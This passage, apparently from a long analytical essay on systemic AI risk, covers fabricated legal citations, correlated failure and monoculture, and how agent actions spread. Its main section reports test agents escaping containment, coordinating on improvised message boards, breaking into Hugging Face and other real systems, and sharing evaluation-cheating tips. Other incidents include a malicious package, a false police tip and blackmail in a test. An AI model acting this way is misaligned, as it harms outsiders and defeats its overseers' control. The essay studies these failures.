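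Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where AI invented material, including some where a court only suspected it. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. By 10 October 2026 it had roughly tripled to 2,184, with 1,492 of the cases in the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

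A minority of the American cases involve lawyers. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Most of the other cases presumably involve people who represented themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the numbers were rising steadily in both groups.

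The database does not show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and many invented citations may go unnoticed. Some of the growth may also come from judges checking more carefully. But citations are among the easiest content to check, since a reader can look up the case, and lawyers face penalties for getting them wrong. So many invented cases still reach the courts that people probably do not catch most errors in content that is harder to verify.

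### When faults arrive together

Correlated failure is a stronger reason for concern than reach. It occurs when the same fault appears in many places at once because they rely on the same model or component. Reach alone does not make AI worse than the people it replaces. An AI system that makes one mistake in 10,000 tasks would make 100 mistakes in a million tasks, but so would a thousand human advisers with the same error rate.

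If a system performs a million tasks a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, it will average 100 failures a day. If the failures are independent, most days will bring between 80 and 120. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily total usually falls from its average, is about 10. If all the tasks succeed or fail together, the average is still 100, but nothing goes wrong on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and all million tasks fail on the remaining day. The standard deviation is then about 10,000. Such a system could easily run for 20 years without a fault, so a clean record would be little evidence that it was safe.

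A single formula covers both cases and everything between them:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. *N* is the number of tasks and *p* is the chance that a given task fails. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks, assumed here to be the same for every pair. It is 0 if one task's failure gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

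In the formula, each of the *N* tasks contributes p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, plus ρp(1 − p) for its correlation with each of the *N* − 1 others. There are *N* individual terms and *N*(*N* − 1) correlation terms, so with enough tasks, correlation accounts for most of the variance even when ρ is tiny.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average faults a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
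| 0.0001 | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | about 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 can describe a serious problem. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, a payment company changes how it writes dates, and the change makes the model fail on 1% of its million daily tasks. On the other 99 days the model makes no mistakes. The average is still 100 faults a day, but all 10,000 come on one day. The correlation, ρ, is almost exactly 0.01.

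Growth smooths out independent faults more than correlated ones. If faults are independent, going from a million tasks to 100 million cuts the standard deviation of the number of faults from 10% of the average to 1%, which is why insurers prefer to pool large numbers of unrelated risks. If the correlation between faults, ρ, stays at 0.01, the standard deviation remains about ten times the average however many tasks there are.

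Bunching does not always matter. If each fault is a mistaken £40 refund, the long-run cost is £4,000 a day either way, and a company with enough money in reserve might not care when it pays. Bunching matters more when people have to correct the faults. Staff who can correct 150 refunds a day would keep up with independent faults almost every day, but would need over two months to clear 10,000 that arrived at once. It matters most when one decision-maker is supposed to catch what another has missed, because a fault they share can make both miss the same error.

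### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this mathematically, using hiring as their example. They showed that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions across a market, even when it is more accurate than the evaluators it replaces and even without a sudden shock.

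Suppose, as a simplified example, that two employers each have a recruiter who overlooks one good applicant in five, and that the recruiters' mistakes are independent. A good applicant then has a 4% chance of being overlooked by both (0.2 × 0.2). An algorithm that overlooks only one in ten is better for each employer individually, but if both use it and it gives them the same answer, 10% of good applicants have no chance with either. Each employer has a reason to switch, and neither bears all the harm from the lost variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan also stress that monoculture is not always harmful. If the shared algorithm overlooked only one good applicant in fifty, both employers would overlook 2% of good applicants, which is still fewer than the 4% that both recruiters overlook.

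Companies often use different models, or give the same model different instructions, so their decisions will rarely be identical. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2022 that systems would still tend to fail in the same way if they shared components, such as training data or an underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much errors overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across all pairs. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a separate comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice.

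Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The models in the study are now old, but if the pattern has held, newer, more accurate ones will share more of their remaining errors.

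These percentages describe how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, whereas ρ describes how often they fail together, so the percentages cannot replace ρ in the formula. They also depend on what counts as chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline and with the choice of models and questions. For example, if one wrong answer is very tempting, people answering independently will choose it too, so random guessing is a poor baseline.

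The reason for the overlap makes little difference, though, to someone who wants one model to check another. The shop might replace its clerk with a second model. If each model errs once in a hundred requests and their errors are independent, both will err on the same request only once in 10,000. But when Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct wherever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company, so a checker from a different developer is probably better, but the shop should not count on a joint error rate of one in 10,000.

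Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers had the same vacancy and each interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a language model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none. Random ranking is a very low baseline, since good recruiters would also agree that some people do not suit the job.

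Applicants as a group may not lose from this. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that employers still hire about as many people, and that applicants with several offers gain more choice over where to work. The harm falls on people whom the shared model underrates. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same work as finding a disproportionate increase in the spread of outcomes for high-risk individuals. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every employer's software makes the same mistake.

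### Does scale make governance easier?

A sceptic could reply that concentration makes governance easier. If 40 clerks in 40 shops misread the returns policy, someone has to find and retrain each of them, but if the shops all use one model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can correct it once. A regulator who examines a handful of developers also covers far more activity than one who visits thousands of shops.

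Anthropic could examine 1.5 million conversations from a single week, which nobody could do for the advice people get from friends. The company also reports that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Sycophancy was the most common cause of the reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found, so reducing it in the model itself should help a very large number of people at once.

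Central repair works best when the developer learns of a fault quickly, controls every copy and can change the model without breaking what others have built on it. The distortion study suggests that developers may not learn of faults quickly. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs kept rating the conversations favourably. A developer who relied on complaints would hear very little about the problem. At 76,000 conversations a day, about 2.3 million would take place during a month's delay in the repair.

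Ordinary training may not remove the fault either. Sharma and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit answers from Claude that could distort a user's judgement. They then had a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, pick the best of up to 32 candidate answers. Its choices neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of distorting answers. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even as sycophancy fell. The researchers could not determine why, and a change in who submits ratings might explain it.

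When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer loses control over the copies. The developer can release a better version but cannot recall the old one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models at finding and exploiting security flaws. If that gap persists, a regulator who watches only the companies with closed models has about half a year before similar hacking ability is available in copies that nobody can withdraw.

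Deployers also change the models they use. One shop adds its own instructions, another trains the model further on past complaints, and a third stays on last year's version because an update once broke its refund system. This variety may make their failures less correlated, but it also means that one repair may not work everywhere. Some faults are outside the model, such as a permission that lets the courier agent write private information into a driver's notes. A better model may do this less often, but the shop still has to fix the permission.

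Attackers can use a published software fix to find and exploit a weakness before users receive the repair. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. A model hosted on its developer's servers avoids most of this delay because the developer can replace it without waiting for users to install an update. When deployers run downloaded copies, publishing a fix can alert attackers to a weakness that many deployers have not yet repaired.

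A fast central update can also spread a new fault to every copy at once. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the new version to 1% of users first and waiting for problems to appear. The other 99% keep the old fault in the meantime, so the developer has to judge whether that fault or a possible new one is more dangerous, often before knowing much about either.

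## How an agent's actions spread beyond its deployment

A developer can limit how many copies of a model carry a new fault by trying an update on 1% of users, but this doesn't contain the effects of an action that one copy has already taken. Premise 4 concerns propagation, the spread of these effects to third parties.

Propagation is easy to confuse with correlated failure, in which the same fault occurs in many places without passing between them, as when one model misreads the returns policy in 40 shops. Propagation carries the effects of an agent's actions outside its deployment. When the courier's driver read about the customer's mother, the actions of one shop's agents had reached a household that had no dealings with the model. Correcting the model ends a correlated failure, but to stop propagation, someone has to block whatever carries the effect outside the deployment.

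### What carries an effect outside

An agent's actions spread most directly through shared systems. When Claude Code deleted branches from a shared server, the mistake could affect colleagues whose work was stored there. Actions can also spread through credentials, because a password or an access token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password) lets an agent act on every system that accepts it. The shop can limit this spread by giving the refund agent its own account, making its credentials expire quickly and keeping it off networks it does not need.

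Agents also affect one another through messages. A model receives everything as text, so a fact from another agent ("the customer has returned the monitor") and an order ("refund her now") arrive in the same form. If an agent that can issue refunds obeys the order, the sender has in effect used that agent's permission to pay. The scaffolding can prevent this by checking who sent each message and whether the sender is authorized to give orders. Developers can also train models to treat instructions from unverified senders only as information.

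When an agent posts to a public page that anyone can edit, or to a public software library, its work stays available after the agent has stopped, and nobody can know in advance everyone who will read or use it. A deployer can let an agent read the web without letting it post. Otherwise, the people who run the site have to find and remove what the agent left there.

Sometimes an agent's actions spread through a person doing their job. If the refund agent sent the police one email saying that a customer was a thief, an officer could investigate her, which the agent could not do itself. The harm would come from the officer's powers. The shop could require a member of staff to approve any message to an outside body, and the officer could check the claim before acting on it.

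Training data is the slowest channel. Developers train models on text from the web and on records of earlier models' work, so an agent's output can influence future models. Developers can filter out text from an agent whose behaviour they do not want to copy, but only if they can tell which text the agent produced.

### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is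 chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The first signs came two months earlier, during training on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages, but failed and left a file there. On 12 May, another agent, which needed a protein database it could not reach, left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload the database file. By the next day, more agents had found such notes and were writing their own.

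OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but it had given them a shared login to the package service, which let them read and write notes without breaking into anything. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information that others had posted.

In early July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found the package service and, through it, each other. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

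Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents reached Hugging Face through a customer of a third company, the cloud-computing provider Modal. On 9 July an agent broke into an application that the customer was running on Modal's machines, and agents then used it as a base on the internet. Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its own platform. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, so the effects could spread again to anyone who came across those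 rows.

The agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Most had already obtained the hidden text for their tasks by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that a scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Agents often treated messages from other agents as permission. One agent wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool, and believes the behaviour carried over to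 agents without the tool.

Agents also passed assignments down long chains. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with that agent. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack.

### Who knew, and when

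| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange notes and reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who trace it to ExploitGym and the board but advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of the package service | OpenAI's incident responders; the service's maker, JFrog, hears of the weakness the next day |
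| 11–13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which locks them out without knowing whose they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, and OpenAI, which asks the next day as a customer whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | An alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security team, which sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
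| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

OpenAI had most of the relevant facts by early July, but not in one place. It acknowledges that the leaders handling the response on 5 and 6 July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the 27 June alert and the May observations as missed chances to prevent the attack.

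The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Luck also played a part in ending the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

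Hugging Face bore much of the burden. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials, hiring forensic specialists and going to the police. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. If the agents had altered those, everyone who used the altered copies could have been affected.

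Several parties could have stopped the agents' actions from spreading. OpenAI could have given each agent a separate login or stopped the test on 27 June. The 14 users could have revoked their exposed credentials, and Hugging Face could have closed the weaknesses that the agents used, as it later did. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' chains of thought but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

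OpenAI erased the message board when it rebuilt the package service after the outage, but agents had a new one running by 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board existed, and had unintentionally rewarded some agents for communicating in unauthorised ways. In one of the training runs behind the model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Rebuilding the service did not undo what the model had learned from that training.

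The counts of agents and messages are estimates. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to dates and questions agreed with the company. The records were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them, and caught it making mistakes. They believe their records cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The broad course of events is more certain, because Hugging Face described the same weekend break-in before it knew OpenAI was involved.

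### A wiki, a software library and a police tip line

For about two months in 2026, some OpenAI agents also exchanged tips on cheating in evaluations through DseWiki, a little-used German-language programming wiki outside the company. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to research by the Nightingale collective described in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and an agent responded by directing the others to a backup page.

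The edits stopped abruptly after the site received visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters reported it. The moderators could remove pages but not stop the agents that wrote them. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name on an open wiki, so the names alone did not prove where the edits came from.

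Public software libraries can spread an agent's work much faster, because many programs download from them automatically. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had stated in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

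In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library for Python software. The package was aimed at a fictional company, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not chosen as a target. The company's scanner had installed the package as part of its routine malware checks on new packages. The package sent back the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its systems.

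Another test used a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic identified the three incidents, the earliest from April, on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

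OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, again because a fictional target had the same name as the site. Models from two rival developers made much the same mistake because both developers relied on the same testing company. This was a correlated failure, and each attack affected an outsider.

In the Philadelphia case, an agent's actions reached a public institution. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the city's police through a website for public tips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was doing a test involving randomly chosen websites and presented itself as someone who might know about the case. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

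A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. The police cannot easily screen out false tips, because a tip line depends on accepting information from strangers. Anthropic could have prevented this one more easily, by testing the model on copies of websites or blocking it from submitting forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw, or got around a requirement to pay a fee or provide an access token for data. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it reported earlier.

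The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In a test that began on 25 July, the agents' instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but nobody told them how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. OpenAI says two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

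In one of the two OpenAI events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. The token gave GPT-5.6 Sol access that its own testers had never granted, even though nobody had set up the two agents to work together.

The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. Disclosure took longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent reached both restricted and public data on health spending. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly rebuked OpenAI, which apologised.

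A delay in telling an affected party about a breach can let the effects spread further, because that party often controls the systems the effects would reach next. A government that does not know about a breach cannot check what the agent saw, warn anyone affected or look for the same weakness elsewhere. Whether the law should set a deadline for such warnings is a separate question about incident reporting.

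There is less evidence that agents' output has spread through later models' training text. Anthropic believes that online stories about hostile, self-interested AI contributed to one model's attempts at blackmail in a fictional test scenario, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, text on the web can shape how a later model behaves, but people presumably wrote most of those stories. In simulations that Anthropic published, agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. The 15,000 wiki edits were public and full of advice on cheating, so a developer collecting web pages could have picked them up, though Nolan's account contains no evidence that one did.

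### Do test incidents predict ordinary use?

Most of these incidents happened under conditions that made them more likely. In the hacking tests, the developers had turned off some safeguards to find out what the models could do, and the models were instructed to attack something. Many of the ExploitGym tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A refund agent with a £50 limit and a returns policy works under very different conditions.

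After the incident, OpenAI ran models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and compared them with models running in its plainer research setup. With the product setup, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, "could fall" doesn't specify the typical reduction, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe. But even a generous allowance for error would leave a big difference, so it would be a mistake to apply the July rates to customers' agents.

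A 100-fold reduction gives less protection if agents recruit one another. Suppose that each agent that joins an attack brings in *r* others on average. One agent that starts an attack then leads, on average, to this many attackers in total:

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1

If *r* is 0.5, each starter produces an average of two attackers, including itself, and if *r* is 0.9, an average of ten. If *r* is above 1, the attack can keep growing until few agents are left to recruit. This is roughly what happened on 11 July, when the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

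Suppose also that one agent in 1,000 would start an attack under test conditions, and one in 100,000 under the production setup. Among 30,000 agents, the expected number of starters falls from 30 to 0.3, but there is still about a 26% chance of at least one, and one may be enough if *r* is above 1. The production setup would probably reduce *r* as well, since agents less likely to start an attack should also be less likely to join one. These figures are invented, but they show why preventing agents from contacting one another can matter as much as making each agent better behaved. Agents that work for different customers and share no message board cannot recruit one another in this way.

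Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others objected to particular tactics, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals suggest that not every capable agent would have behaved the same way. But one agent's refusal did not stop the others, and fewer than one in ten of the agents active during the attack stayed out of it. Refusal protects outsiders only if most agents refuse, or if a refusal alerts someone who can end the test.

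Some models are also more willing than others to take harmful actions. Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better on the real internet. But they might have behaved just as badly, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written the same thing while attacking real systems.

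These rates come from a scenario that Anthropic designed to provoke the behaviour, so 30% is not the chance that a customer's agent will attack a stranger. The rates are more useful for comparing models. The fall from 80% to 30% suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training. It also means that one model's safety record is a poor guide to how safe its replacement will be.

A single good outcome is weak evidence too. The third model in Anthropic's July announcement stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, and Anthropic presented this as encouraging. In September, the company reported that the model usually continued the attack when rerun from points in the same transcript. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

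The company also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the main problem was the test setup rather than the models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Both accounts came from the developer, as did much of the evidence on the other incidents. Krueger, an AI researcher whom Nolan quotes, argues that groups such as METR depend on the companies' goodwill for access, which limits how hard they can press them.

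Not all the incidents came from hacking tests. The OpenAI agents that began leaving notes in May were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. On 13 May, one agent in that training run used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the file it needed. The Philadelphia tip came from a test on ordinary websites, and Anthropic's October disclosure covers the company's internal use of Claude as well as its tests. The effects in these cases were small, but nobody had told the agents to attack anything. In both the May tasks and ExploitGym, agents met an obstacle they could not get past by legitimate means. Such obstacles, including missing files and expired logins, are common in ordinary work.

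OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled agents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly an ordinary one. The ordinary explanation does cover much of what happened. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet, and OpenAI says that long-established security principles, such as limited permissions and separate networks, remain as important as ever. But this does not explain why agents with the same tools and obstacles behaved so differently, or why Mythos 5 continued when Anthropic's reruns gave it stronger signs that its target was real.

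The reassuring evidence depends on safeguards that an ordinary deployer may not have. The 100-fold reduction applied to models running with OpenAI's own production instructions and software. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three July incidents, and that the automated checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. A shop that builds its own scaffolding may have some of these protections or none, and one that downloads an open-weight model has only those it installs itself. The household that receives the courier has no say in which setup the shop chooses.

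## Opacity in a single system

The household that receives the courier cannot see how the shop's agents work, and the shop itself can see only part of it. According to premise 5, this opacity delays the discovery of faults and makes it harder to tell who caused them. How far this is true depends on who is examining the system and what they need to find out.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

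Suppose a baker asks her bank for £20,000 to replace an oven, and the bank's software rejects the application. She needs to know whether the software used correct information about her and what she could change. The loan officer needs to know when to overrule the software. A regulator needs to know whether the bank turns down more women than men with similar finances. The regulator might be able to find this out from records of the last 100,000 decisions, but the baker could not learn from them why she was refused.

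Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms, which call for different remedies. One source is secrecy. The bank's software may be a simple points formula that its maker refuses to publish. The baker would have scored 580, needed 600 and lost 30 points for a missed phone bill. If the law makes the company disclose the formula, she can see why she fell short and, if she did pay the bill, ask for a correction. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the real example of COMPAS, a tool that some American courts consult in sentencing. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it, but its maker protects it as a trade secret.

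Another source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. If the maker publishes the formula as 3,000 lines of code, the baker still needs someone to read it for her. A consumer group could hire a programmer to do that and tell her about the phone bill.

The hardest kind of opacity to remedy comes from a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a model that is trained on millions of past loans and combines thousands of details about each applicant. The missed bill no longer lowers the baker's score by a fixed 30 points, because its effect depends on everything else in her application. The engineer who built the model can read every number in it and still not be able to give a reason she would recognise. The bank can, however, run altered copies of her application through the model and discover that it would have approved her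 with £4,000 more in yearly sales. That gives her something to aim for, but other changes might have worked as well, and the test doesn't show whether the decision was based on good reasons. The bank could also go back to the points formula and accept any loss of accuracy.

| Source of opacity | Publish the software | Have an expert explain it | Test altered applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Works | Fails while the software is secret | Helps, if the bank allows it |
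| Lack of skill | Does little for the baker | Works | Helps |
| Mismatch with human reasoning | Does little for anyone | Does little | Shows what would change the result, but not why |

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if that person does not then know every step that matters. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, connects this to decisions by treating a process as opaque when the person responsible cannot survey its steps in time. If the bank's model performs ten billion multiplications for each application, an analyst checking one a second, day and night, would need more than 300 years. Experiments might reveal the main reasons within a month, which would be soon enough for next year's audit but too late for a baker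 whose oven has already failed.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. They distinguish opacity that people could overcome with enough time and skill from opacity that nobody can overcome, and think that virtually every model trained on a large dataset has at least some of both.

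### When an opaque system acts

People often rely on advice they cannot fully understand, such as a doctor's, but they can decline it. Wood and Rebera describe a security service's system that looks for possible threats and wrongly flags an unarmed person. If the system only advises, an officer watches the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If it controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may fire before anyone watches the video, and nobody can stop it if it is out of contact with its operators.

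The officer can catch this mistake without understanding the system, because she has her own evidence and time to look at it. With the autonomous weapon, the security service has to anticipate the mistake instead, by limiting where and when the weapon may operate. Wood and Rebera point out that this may be impossible when users do not know what mistakes the system could make or why. Opacity therefore does more damage once a system acts, because the people in charge have to predict mistakes that they could previously have caught by checking.

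The baker's bank faces a milder version of this. A loan officer can reverse a refusal the next day. But suppose the bank turns its software into an agent that manages overdrafts, and at two in the morning it cuts the baker's limit from £5,000 to nothing. Her payment for flour fails at six, and the supplier cancels the delivery. Even if the bank works out what happened by noon and restores the overdraft, she has already lost the morning's baking. Opacity matters more when actions take effect quickly and are hard to undo. An opaque agent would be little worse than an opaque adviser if the bank could always reverse its actions without any loss.

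The contrast also assumes that people who receive advice consider declining it. On 14 July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota after AI had linked her to a bank fraud. As Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, she stayed in jail until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges. The software had no power to arrest anyone. Prosecutors brought the charges and police made the arrest, and whatever checking they did failed to prevent her from spending more than five months in jail.

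The system could hardly have harmed Lipps more if it had been able to order arrests itself. Her case can't show how often investigators catch such errors, since the ones they catch rarely make the news, but it shows that keeping a system in an advisory role is not enough. An opaque system that gives advice is safer than one that acts on its own only if someone has independent evidence, time to examine it and a motive to disagree. Even these conditions may not be enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown on their screens.

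Wood and Rebera accept that a person with a formal veto may lack real control. The person may understand the system poorly, react too slowly (as in high-speed share trading) or trust machines too readily. They propose treating human judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. A military commander should by default avoid opaque systems, and hand work to one only when doing it all herself would leave her unable to judge the decisions that matter most. For example, she might let a system intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on decisions about people.

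This is sensible advice about where to spend attention, and it fits the evidence that people review plans more carefully than long series of commands. But it depends heavily on the commander noticing that her judgement is failing, which exhausted people are often bad at. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by saying that her superiors should withhold such systems from anyone who lacks the self-knowledge to use them. They also argue that machines cannot match human sensitivity to a situation, because if anyone could write it down, programmers would already have coded it. That argument is weak against machine learning, which often picks up patterns that nobody has written down. The case for human judgement is stronger when it rests on responsibility, since a commander, unlike a missile system, can answer for a decision.

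### How much written reasoning reveals

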